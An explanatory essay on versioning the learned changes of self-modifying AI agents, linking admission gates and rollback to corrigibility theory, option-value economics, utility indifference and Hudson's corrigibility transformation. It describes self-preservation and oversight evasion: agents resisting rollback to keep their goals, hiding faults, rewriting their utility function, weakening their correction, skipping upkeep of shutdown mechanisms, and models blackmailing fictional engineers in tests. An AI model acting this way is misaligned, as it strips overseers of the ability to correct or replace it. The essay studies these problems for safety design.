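# Non-Destructive Update: Should a Learning System Propose Its Changes as New Versions Instead of Applying Them in Place?

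## What a non-destructive update is, and what corrigibility asks for

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks through tools such as a file system, a browser or a company's databases. Many keep learning after release. They write notes for later sessions, revise their own instructions and build new tools, and in some systems their experience is also used to update the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Non-destructive update is the principle that each of these changes should create a new version beside the old one and never overwrite it.

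*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps applying a destructive action to the wrong file. From this failure, the agent derives the rule "verify the target path before any destructive action." Suppose it writes the rule into its instruction file and trims two older rules to make room. A week later, it starts failing at clean-up jobs it used to do well, halting before every deletion. The new rule may have caused the problem, or the loss of an old one may have, but the operator can't check or restore the earlier wording because the file contains only the current text. This is an in-place update, a learned change that overwrites the previous state so that no one can read it again.

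Suppose instead that the agent saves its revised instructions as version 8 and leaves version 7 alone. Version 8 is then a candidate, a proposed version not yet adopted. An admission gate, a process outside the agent, decides whether the candidate becomes the active version, which a movable pointer marks as in use. Where possible, the gate that Tayebati and colleagues built reruns sessions that went wrong and up to two protected cases, which are tasks the agent already does well. It rejects a rule that fixes the wrong-file problem but worsens a protected case by more than a set margin. If version 8 passes and still turns out badly, the operator moves the pointer back to version 7, which is called a rollback. The agent writes the same rule in response to the same failure as before, but now a process outside the agent decides whether the rule takes effect, and the old text survives.

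Here, a "learned change" is any lasting change that experience makes to how an agent behaves. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition. It counts an update if the agent's experience drives it and its effect on behaviour persists, but it does not count following an instruction during a single conversation.

### Where the learning sits

Gao and colleagues sort the parts of an agent that can change into the model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools and its architecture. For versioning, it helps to group them instead as weights, memory, instructions, and tools together with harness code, because each is copied and read differently. The harness is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and permissions.

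A model's weights are simple to copy because they are stored as files, though the files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Nobody can read through the weights and see what the model recently learned, so in practice people compare two sets of weights mostly by running both and observing what they do.

Instructions are at the other extreme, since they are a few pages of text that anyone can copy instantly and read in a few minutes. Memory, the notes and records that an agent looks up in later sessions, is usually text as well, so a person can read any single entry, but there can be too many to read them all. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for a memory feature on its agent platform, one store can hold up to 10,000 entries, and several sessions can write to it.

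Tools and harness code are ordinary program files, which programmers have long experience copying and reviewing. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the agent rewrites its own harness while it works, starting from only about 1,000 lines of code. But code depends on things that a copy of the source does not include, such as libraries, running processes and the current version of some outside service.

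Krentsel and colleagues count readability as a reason to prefer learning that shows up in code, prompts and skills, which operators can inspect, test and revise, over learning that goes only into weights. That seems right, but an operator who reads a rule learns what it says and less about what the agent will do with it alongside several dozen others. Learning also doesn't always stay where an operator can read it. *ENGRAM (2026)* describes a method that trains the contents of an agent's memory into its weights and then removes the memory records.

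### Three separable demands

The principle bundles together three demands that a designer could meet one at a time.

- **Retention:** the previous version survives every learned change, intact and readable.
- **Separate adoption:** the agent proposes changes, and something outside its control decides which of them take effect.
- **Working rollback:** someone can restore the earlier version in practice, and the agent then behaves as it did before.

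Krentsel and colleagues give exact statements of the first two, which they call contracts. Write H(d_t) for the record of messages, tool calls and harness replacements at step t. The storage contract requires H(d_t) to be a prefix of H(d_{t+1}). New entries go on the end, and nothing already in the record changes or disappears. Memory and other working files may take new values, but their earlier versions have to remain. For adoption, let π_t be the harness code in use, π′ a candidate, s_t the state of the whole system, and G a check, the "guardian", that returns 1 or 0. Then

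π_{t+1} = π′ if G(s_t, π′) = 1, and π_{t+1} = π_t otherwise.

The agent may write any π′, including one that crashes on launch, but it cannot activate π′ without G. How much protection this gives depends on what G checks. Exo's default guardian checks only that the new code builds, so although the authority to adopt an update sits outside the agent, a harness that builds cleanly but behaves worse still passes. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge this and leave stricter guardians to future work.

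Many systems meet one demand and miss another. A learner that saves a checkpoint of its weights after every round of training and always runs the latest one has perfect retention but no separate adoption, because each change is live before anybody has looked at it. Anthropic's memory stores work similarly. Every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can alter afterwards, which provides a good audit trail, but an agent with write access changes the live memory directly, and the next read returns the new text. Rollback is possible but somewhat manual, because Anthropic provides no dedicated restore command and a developer has to fetch the old version and write its content back.

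The same platform has another feature that comes much closer to the full principle. A "dreaming" session tidies up a fragmented memory store by writing a new store and leaving the original unmodified. The developer then switches sessions over to the new one. If the result is poor, the developer can keep using the original until someone deletes it, which Anthropic suggests as one way to complete the process.

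*ENGRAM* has the opposite gap. Before its method removes any memory records, a verification gate compares the updated model without those records against the old model with them. This is a more thorough test than checking whether code builds. But once the update passes, the records are deleted from the store, including any evidence that might have exposed a mistake the comparison missed.

A system can also keep every version, put each one through a strict gate, and still be unable to restore its earlier behaviour. Suppose the operator of the file-handling agent restores version 7 of its instructions, which calls a tool that another team has since replaced. The agent has its old instructions again but doesn't behave as it did before. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents (2026)* therefore calls for rollback to be "a tested recovery procedure" and lists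 what a complete recovery package may need. Besides the old configuration, the list includes the versions of tools and interfaces, feature flags, routing state, information on whether the old version can still read the current memory format, and any migration steps. If a candidate has altered the agent's memory, rollback may also mean restoring a copy of that memory.

Exo shows how easily a system can meet the other demands without fully meeting this one. Its rollback restores an earlier version of the harness code and then activates it through the guardian, like any other replacement. The old code presumably has to be built again in the current environment, so the build may fail if the agent has since changed the installed libraries. Exo can save and restore the working environment separately, but this helps only if the operator saved it before the change.

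### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the principle requires that every learned change, wherever it is stored, become a new version and meet all three demands, and that old versions be kept permanently.

One way to weaken this requirement is to apply it only to certain kinds of change. Exo and the Self-Healing Harness do this by design, holding the model's weights fixed and versioning only code or written rules, where copies are easy to keep and people can read the differences. A designer could also base the restriction on a change's consequences, for example by requiring new versions only for changes that affect an agent's permissions.

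The other way is to set a time limit. Anthropic retains memory versions for 30 days and keeps the recent versions of any live memory for longer. Developers who want a fuller history can export it. A time limit works well for faults that show up quickly, but it does little for a rule that misfires only when the agent closes the books at the end of the financial year.

The strong form is easy to attack because it fails if even one kind of learned change ought to be erased, or takes more resources to keep than the benefit could justify. The weaker forms are harder to refute, but someone has to specify which changes they don't cover before anyone knows which change will go wrong.

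### Where the engineering idea comes from

Programmers worked out how to keep old states long before anyone wanted to apply the idea to a learning agent. *Making Data Structures Persistent* (Driscoll, Sarnak and colleagues, 1989) calls an ordinary data structure "ephemeral" because changing it destroys the old version. A persistent structure keeps its old versions accessible. Partial persistence lets people read any version but modify only the newest. Full persistence also lets them modify an old version, which creates a new version that branches off from it. If an agent goes back from version 8 to version 7 and then learns something new, it produces a version 9 that descends from 7, which only full persistence allows.

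Driscoll and colleagues also review the obvious ways to keep old versions. One can store a snapshot, a full copy of the state, after every change, but the time and space this takes grow with the size of the structure. One can store only the sequence of changes, which takes little space, but reaching version i then means redoing the first i changes. Or one can store the changes plus a snapshot of every kth version, which takes some space for the copies and some time to redo changes. For structures made of linked nodes, they found a better method that uses, on average, a constant amount of extra space for each elementary change. Learned weights are not structured that way, so the trade-off between copying and rebuilding still applies to them.

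In business software, the sequence of changes is called an event log. Programs add every change to it in order and never remove an entry. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, describes applications that route every change through such a log, so that a programmer can reconstruct any past state by replaying it. He notes that an entry reading "add $10 to Martin's account" is easy to reverse, while "set Martin's account to $110" is not, unless someone also recorded the earlier balance. The first entry is a delta, a stored difference between two versions that lets one rebuild either version from the other. The agent that overwrote its instruction file made the second kind of change, and no one had saved the earlier version.

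Git, a version control system for program code, takes a snapshot of all the files each time a programmer commits work. For files that have not changed, it stores only a link to the copy it already has. Almost everything a programmer does in Git adds data, so work is very hard to lose once it has been committed, though uncommitted work is still easy to lose. Researchers have begun to apply these tools to agents more or less directly. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle (2026)* argues for storing agent memory in Git, and *ChronoMem (2026)* combines an event log with snapshots for the same purpose.

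This inheritance covers retention well and rollback fairly well, but offers much less on separate adoption. In a software team, people provide that separation through the custom that someone other than the author reviews a change before it goes live. An agent that pursues goals might also have a stake in which of its versions is current, unlike a ledger or a source file.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) supplied the technical vocabulary for the worry about that stake. It defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though rational agents have an incentive, by default, to resist. An agent can have this incentive without any malice. Suppose it acts to maximise a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes. Outcomes usually score higher by U if the agent keeps maximising U. An agent that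 sees its programmers coming to replace U, or to switch the agent off, therefore expects outcomes to score lower by U and has a reason to stop them.

Soares and colleagues list four things that a corrigible agent must do at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
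4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The last condition bears most directly on learning, because every learned change is a self-modification, though often a tiny one. Soares and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that writes the control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. When someone presses the button, both the agent and the machinery must stop, and the machinery must do so safely. The agent must therefore have written that behavior into the software beforehand, which takes time and effort.

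They then narrow the problem to the shutdown button and ask for a utility function with five properties. It should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It should encourage the agent to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should leave the agent pursuing the goals its programmers originally gave it, even if those goals are flawed. They knew of no function with all five properties, and utility indifference, the technique they examine most closely, fails to meet the requirement for successors.

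Versions help with some of this. If every self-modification has to be reviewed as a candidate before it goes live, someone can test whether the new version still stops on command. If the test was wrong, the earlier version that did stop is still available. Keeping old versions also makes the programmers' power to alter the system more useful. Soares and colleagues remark that with the AI of their day one could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily" after finding a bug. If an agent has overwritten itself for months, its operators can still stop and modify it, but they may not know what to change it back to.

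Keeping versions protects much less against manipulation. An agent can attach a misleading justification to a candidate version, or write a candidate that passes the tests and misbehaves later. Soares and colleagues were wary of building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a capable enough agent might get around limits that looked solid to the people who set them. An admission gate is one such limit. Tayebati and colleagues leave this problem out of scope by assuming that the agent is not trying to beat the gate. The 2015 definition treats corrigibility as a disposition of the agent, whereas non-destructive update is a property of the machinery around it, so an agent could willingly accept every correction and still have overwritten the only copy of the version its operators want to restore.

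## What the ability to undo a change is worth

The economic argument for keeping decisions reversible began with decisions about land use. A government that leaves an old forest standing can still let a developer clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that this asymmetry justifies more caution about development than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits suggests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

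The averages leave out what the planner may learn by next year. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to choose after new information arrives, compared with committing now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation for two periods. Let θ stand for whatever the planner doesn't yet know, B₂(0, θ) for the second-period benefit if the forest stands, B₂(1, θ) for the benefit if it has gone, and E for the average over the possible values of θ. Then

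quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the average result for a planner who learns θ and then picks the better option. The second is the average result for a planner who has to pick without knowing θ. The first can't be smaller, because a planner who knows θ can always make the same choice as one who doesn't. The two are equal if nothing the planner could learn would change the choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing when more information can't resolve the ignorance.

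The planner keeps the forest option open by not acting, but the operator of an agent can adopt an update and still be able to go back, provided the earlier version survives. Saving version 7 before switching to version 8 makes the decision reversible and only requires storing a copy.

### A worked example

Suppose that, over some period, an update has a 0.9 probability of gaining 1 unit of value and a 0.1 probability of containing a fault that loses 20. If the agent applies the update in place and nobody can undo it, the update's expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If the operator instead keeps the old version, notices any fault after a tenth of the period and rolls back at once, the fault loses only 2. The expected value is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, minus the value of the resources used to keep the old version.

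With rollback the update is worth 0.7. An operator without rollback would turn it down and get 0 rather than apply it and get −1.1, so the copy is worth at most 0.7, not the full difference of 1.8. The copy is worth less for a safer update. If the chance of a fault were 2 percent, the update would be worth 0.58 in place and 0.94 with rollback, a difference of 0.36.

An operator who could find out without any loss, before adopting an update, whether it was faulty would do better still. They would adopt the good updates, refuse the bad ones and expect 0.9, which is the quasi-option value in this example. Rollback falls short of this by 0.2 because the operator learns about a fault by suffering its effects for a while. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does, but much of the information about an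 agent's update comes only from running it.

So far, the operator notices every fault. Let d be the probability that a fault goes unnoticed for the whole period. A fault now costs 2(1 − d) + 20d on average, or 2 + 18d, and the value of the update is

0.9 − 0.1(2 + 18d) = 0.7 − 1.8d.

This reaches zero at d ≈ 0.39. If the operator misses more than about four faults in ten, the update isn't worth adopting, even though the old version is intact and a rollback would work perfectly. Slow detection lowers the expected value similarly, as this table shows.

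| Time until a noticed fault is rolled back | No faults missed | 20% missed | 40% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the period | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Three tenths | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.26 |
| Half the period | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

Rollback is therefore only as valuable as the operator's ability to detect faults. Fisher makes this point more generally, arguing that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker will learn something, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker can still act on it. The threshold of 0.39 applies only to this example. If the fault caused a loss of 100 instead of 20, the update would have a negative value even if the operator caught every fault within a tenth of the period. Rolling back at every dip in performance would not fix the problem, because it would also undo good updates. If the operator rolled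 back three good updates in ten, a tenth of the way into the period, the value would fall from 0.70 to about 0.46.

Two incidents at AI companies give some idea of how long it takes to detect a bad change. Staff made the changes in both cases, not a learning agent, but detection poses much the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

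The second case went much more slowly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes. The first came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium so that the interface would stop appearing frozen, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor tests reproduced the faults. Because each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20. Restoring a default setting takes little work, so nearly all the delay was in finding out what to restore. An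 agent that revises its own instructions several times a day could routinely produce this kind of overlap.

### When an update changes the judge

In the worked example, the update doesn't change the person who looks for faults. An agent that assesses its own changes doesn't have this advantage, because the update has already changed it by the time it looks for faults.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when self-modification goes wrong for idealised agents that maximise expected utility and can choose their own next policy or utility function. They thought that agents clever enough to find unexpected ways of modifying themselves might still be some way off. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes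 to deployed systems. This makes the theory more relevant, though today's agents are much messier than the idealised ones.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores the future by whichever utility function it will have at that point. Such an agent will exploit the bug. With a discount factor of γ per step, the replacement gives it a total score of 1/(1 − γ), and they prove that no other policy can score higher. The agent may then play terrible chess, but if its operator asks whether the change was an improvement, it can truthfully answer that its score is now perfect.

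A second agent, which Everitt and colleagues call "ignorant", judges the future by its present utility function but predicts that future as if it would keep its present policy. It therefore rates harmless and disastrous self-modifications equally and may damage itself by accident. The third agent, called "realistic", also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts what its changed self would do. This agent does not exploit the chess bug, because a successor that no longer aimed to win would win less. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy it adopts will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as the original policy's.

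Reviewers should judge a learned change by the standard that was in force before it, which is easier if that standard still exists. An agent that overwrites its notes on what counts as a good result deletes the old standard along with the old behaviour. If version 7 is kept, someone can score version 8 by version 7's standard and see where the two versions disagree.

But Everitt and colleagues' result is a poor reason to let the old agent judge proposed changes. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, which a real learning system usually doesn't. The agent also preserves its original utility function whether or not that function was right. If the designers want to correct a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An admission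 gate under human control can apply the old standard to each candidate with no goals of its own to protect, and people can revise that standard when they find it was wrong.

An update can also make an agent harder to correct later while leaving its present judgement mostly intact. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a tension between utility and learning, in which changes that improve an agent's performance now can erode the conditions it needs to learn from later feedback. The paper uses "corrective leverage" to mean how far a limited correction changes the learner in a way that generalises. Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and it edits its own update rule so that corrections count for less and less. The agent may keep getting better at its tasks, and the correction procedure still runs,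 but each correction changes the agent less. Corrective leverage can also fall if the agent's capacity grows so large that it can fit a small batch of corrections as isolated exceptions and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

The experimental evidence for this is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic data, using a fixed optimisation budget in one condition and 2.4 times that budget in the other. The extra training barely changed accuracy, which went from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. They then gave both classifiers the same small corrective intervention and measured the improvement on held-out correction data. The longer-trained classifier improved by about 12 percent less, 0.0044 against 0.0050, but the error ranges were 0.0033 and 0.0039, nearly as large as the improvements. The classifier also didn't choose its own edits, so the experiment tests the effect of training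 for too long. Wang and colleagues present it as a toy illustration. They can also cite earlier research on deep networks that lose the ability to learn from new experience, but this doesn't show that agents would choose such changes for themselves.

Still, the mechanism is plausible enough to affect what a gate should check. Wang and colleagues propose giving a system a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much the system changes. An operator who has kept both versions can give copies of version 7 and version 8 the same batch and see whether version 8 is harder to teach. Wang and colleagues also insist that the agent be unable to edit the gate.

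Damage to the judge also breaks the assumption above that d is a fixed property of the monitoring. If the agent monitors itself, a faulty update can raise d just when detection matters. If a self-monitoring agent misses 20 percent of planted faults while it is working normally, the update would seem to be worth 0.34. But if the faults that arise in practice also impair its monitoring, so that it misses 60 percent of them, the update is actually worth −0.38.

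### The costs of staying with the old version

One objection is that keeping the old version can also do harm. While the file-handling agent's new rule waits for approval, the agent may go on deleting the wrong files. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. In that sense, the benefits lost while a good update is delayed are irreversible too. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible.

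This is a good objection to making every update wait, but much of the principle doesn't require waiting. An operator can save version 7 and switch to version 8 within the same second. Only separate adoption imposes a delay, and its length depends on what the gate does. Being able to undo a change is often a reason to adopt it sooner.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows this for a society deciding how fast to take up AI. In Gans's model, people discover harms only by using the technology, so waiting teaches them nothing. Let b be the benefit per period, D the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse course, full adoption is worth

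b − μD + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the gamble in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second, which happens only if no harm has appeared. The total is positive when μ < (1 + δ)b/(D + δb). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoff formula.)

With numbers like those in the worked example, b = 1 and D = 21, and with δ close to 1, adoption is worthwhile up to a 9.1 percent chance of harm. A planner who ignored learning would adopt only up to 4.8 percent. If adoption is irreversible, Gans's planner adopts in full only below about 2.4 percent. Reversibility therefore nearly quadruples the risk that justifies full adoption. The update with a 10 percent chance of a fault is slightly too risky to adopt here, because in Gans's model the fault runs for a whole period before anyone reacts.

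The opposing case makes a different assumption about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both use and waiting, but assume that nobody can scale a technology back down. The regulator then gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap as information arrives. An operator follows a similar policy by giving an update to a few sessions first and then to more. Gradual rollout makes most sense for updates that affect irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending payments, because restoring the old version won't undo them.

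How long to hold an update back depends on what testing can find in that time. Suppose the gate in the worked example takes a tenth of the period to test each candidate, which loses 0.09 in gains. If the tests catch every fault, the update is worth 0.81, compared with 0.70 for adopting at once and rolling back when necessary. If they catch fewer than about 45 percent of faults, adopting at once is better. Much weaker tests can be enough for an urgent repair, because the current version does damage until it is replaced.

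### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People who know they can reverse a decision may also put less thought into it. The evidence for this in AI is suggestive but indirect. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes companies rushing generative AI into their products and then withdrawing features within days. In the GPT-4o case, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway because its formal tests and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI doesn't cite easy rollback as a reason for launching, and competition could explain much of the haste at any company.

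An operator who can undo updates can also reasonably accept riskier ones. In the worked example, an in-place update is worth adopting only if the chance of a fault is below 4.8 percent. If every fault is detected and the faulty update is rolled back after a tenth of the period, that limit rises to 33 percent. An operator who kept to the old limit would reject many updates worth adopting.

The danger is that an operator will relax the standard for updates as if monitoring caught every fault. If 20 percent of faults go unnoticed, an update is worth adopting only when its chance of a fault is below about 15 percent. An operator who adopts updates with a 10 percent chance of a fault gains 0.34 on each, on average. If the operator trusts the undo button and lets that chance rise to 20 percent, each update loses 0.32 on average. The operator may not realise this, because the most harmful faults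 are the ones nobody has noticed. The gate's standard should therefore depend on a measured rate of missed faults, which an operator can estimate by planting known faults in test copies and counting how many the monitoring catches. OpenAI tightened its own standard after the rollback, committing to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good.

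## Whether keeping versions makes an agent accept correction

Suppose version 7 of the file-handling agent tries to delete files nobody needs, but people praise it whenever it frees a lot of disk space, so version 8 aims to free as much space as it can instead. The operators see version 8 deleting files people want and decide to go back to version 7. If version 8 expects that it would free 100 gigabytes tomorrow and version 7 only 60, it counts the rollback as a loss of 40 gigabytes. Version 8 therefore has a reason to prevent the rollback, even if doing so means freeing almost 40 gigabytes less.

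Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal from changing. Researchers call this goal preservation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) treats shutdown and goal change as nearly the same event, on the grounds that shutdown is a kind of goal update and an agent with a new goal is much like a replacement for the old agent.

A rollback changes an agent's goals whenever the two versions have different goals. Version 7 might have resisted the update to version 8, and version 8 has the same kind of reason to resist a rollback. The stored copy of version 7 would presumably favour the rollback if anyone ran it, but only version 8, which the operators want to replace, is running and making decisions.

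Many learned changes don't change the agent's goals. Suppose version 8 differs from version 7 only in having a rule about checking file paths. If version 8 predicts that version 7 would do the job better, it has no reason to resist being rolled back. But it may wrongly predict that the new rule helps, which gives it a reason to resist even though both versions have the same goals.

A store that the agent can't write to stops it from deleting version 7, but the agent could still hide the damage so that nobody asks for a rollback. In the worked example above, that would raise d, the share of faults that go unnoticed. Some models have already resisted shutdown in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid it.

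Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deception and interference would still want what the penalties are meant to block, so it would search for methods the penalties don't cover. Leaving the agent unsure of its goal, so that it treats corrections as information about what people want, doesn't always solve the problem either. In their counterexample, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction would willingly learn which drugs satisfy people most, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

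### Compensating the agent for correction

Utility indifference is meant to remove an agent's reason to resist correction by compensating it for whatever it would lose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI would naturally respond by trying to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that, at each point in its history, the average value of the worlds where a chosen event happens equals the average value of those where it doesn't. The AI then gains nothing by making the event more or less likely.

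Soares and colleagues put this into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. U_N scores outcomes by the agent's normal goal, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

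The term f equals the utility the agent would have expected without the press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. For a rollback, suppose version 8 expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from handing over properly to version 7. The compensation is then 8, and the agent expects 10 either way. A fixed f wouldn't work for long, because the agent's prospects change. An agent that started out indifferent and then won the lottery would have much more to lose from shutdown.

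With this compensation, the agent will not accept even a small loss to change the probability of a press. It also cooperates after a press, because f depends only on what it did earlier and can't affect its choice now. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the agent may still have a reason to avoid states where someone could press the button, or to turn itself into an agent with no button, if its compensation matches only what it would expect after reaching such a state.

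Even the careful version gives the agent no reason to maintain the mechanism for correcting it. Suppose keeping the rollback procedure working takes effort worth 0.01, and a failed rollback would score −1,000 by U_S. If the agent does the maintenance, it expects 9.99 from normal work, and f brings the rollback case up to 9.99 as well. If it skips the maintenance, it expects 10 from normal work, and f adds 1,010 to the rollback case, which cancels the whole loss and leaves 10. The agent therefore skips the maintenance, and Soares and colleagues prove that it will do so however small the saving and however large the damage. A version store needs an agent that meets the higher standard in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which is that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

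Indifference also has a side effect that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. For example, if an agent gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the coin is worth 5. But an indifferent agent values each action by what it would expect given that nobody presses the button. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Such an agent would trigger its own rollback after poor results and might take wild gambles, because its calculation leaves out the bad outcomes.

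An agent that asks for its own shutdown isn't always a problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, because people may want an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The indifferent agent, however, reacts to a low score on a goal, and that goal may be what is wrong.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a repair called causal indifference. Their agent maximises

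E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)],

where R^N is the normal reward, R^S the reward for shutting down properly, and H records whether the person lets the agent continue (1) or stops it (0). The "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting H from outside, so that H carries no news about the coin. Building the arm then gains nothing. Maintenance is worth 9.99 + 2 = 11.99, against 10 − 1,000 = −990 for neglect, so the agent now does the maintenance. Carey and Everitt show that causally indifferent agents avoid creating subagents that ignore shutdown. Their guarantee assumes that obedience is possible and that the agent leaves the person well enough informed to know when to stop it.

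The sum counts the shutdown case in full even if a request is very unlikely, so an agent could spend a lot of effort preparing for a rollback that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

### Rewarding the agent as if it could refuse

Hudson aims for acceptance without this loss of performance. In one example, an agent walking to a target must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables the requests. Hudson only ranks the agent's options, so the numbers here are illustrative. A request comes half the time and shutdown is worth 0, so the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 5 if it accepts. Pressing the button first is worth 9 because it takes a little longer.

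Simple changes to the rules fail here. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent presses the button, because pressing it is worth 9 and accepting shutdown on the direct route is worth only 5. If the designer gives the agent a reward of r for each shutdown, accepting on the direct route is worth 5 + r/2, which is better than refusing only when r is more than 10. But then shutdown is worth more than reaching the target, and the agent will try to cause it.

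The transformation has four steps:

1. Split each action into a base action and a decision about updates. Write a₀ for taking action a while refusing any update that arrives, and a₁ for taking it while accepting. Refusing has no cost.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal G in the long run if the agent refused updates. In situation s, this is Q_G(s, a₀).
3. Reward the agent with that prediction as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or accepts, and give it no interest in later rewards.
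4. Add a small bonus δ for accepting.

The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable requests first, refusing | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accepting | 9 | 9 + δ |

Accepting on the direct route is now the best option, at 10 + δ. The button is pointless because the agent can simply refuse shutdown without taking the detour, though refusing loses the bonus. The agent also gains nothing by provoking a request, because the bonus rewards willingness to accept, whether or not a request arrives. The agent cares only about its immediate reward but still plans well, because the prediction already takes the future into account.

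Hudson proves that the agent serves the original goal as well as before until somebody requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway through. It has no incentive to tamper with its reward, because it receives the reward before the action has any effect. The method excludes goals that include their own preservation as an end in itself. It also covers only updates sent through channels the designers have designated, so the agent may still resist anyone else's changes.

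### What the experiments found

Hudson trained small neural networks on a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Agents were meant to disable the undesignated tile, walk to the target and accept shutdown if a request came through the designated tile, which happened 90 percent of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in about 90 percent of tests, while agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10 percent. Agents that couldn't refuse often disabled the designated tile instead, in 63 percent of tests when both tiles were active and 80 percent when only the designated one was.

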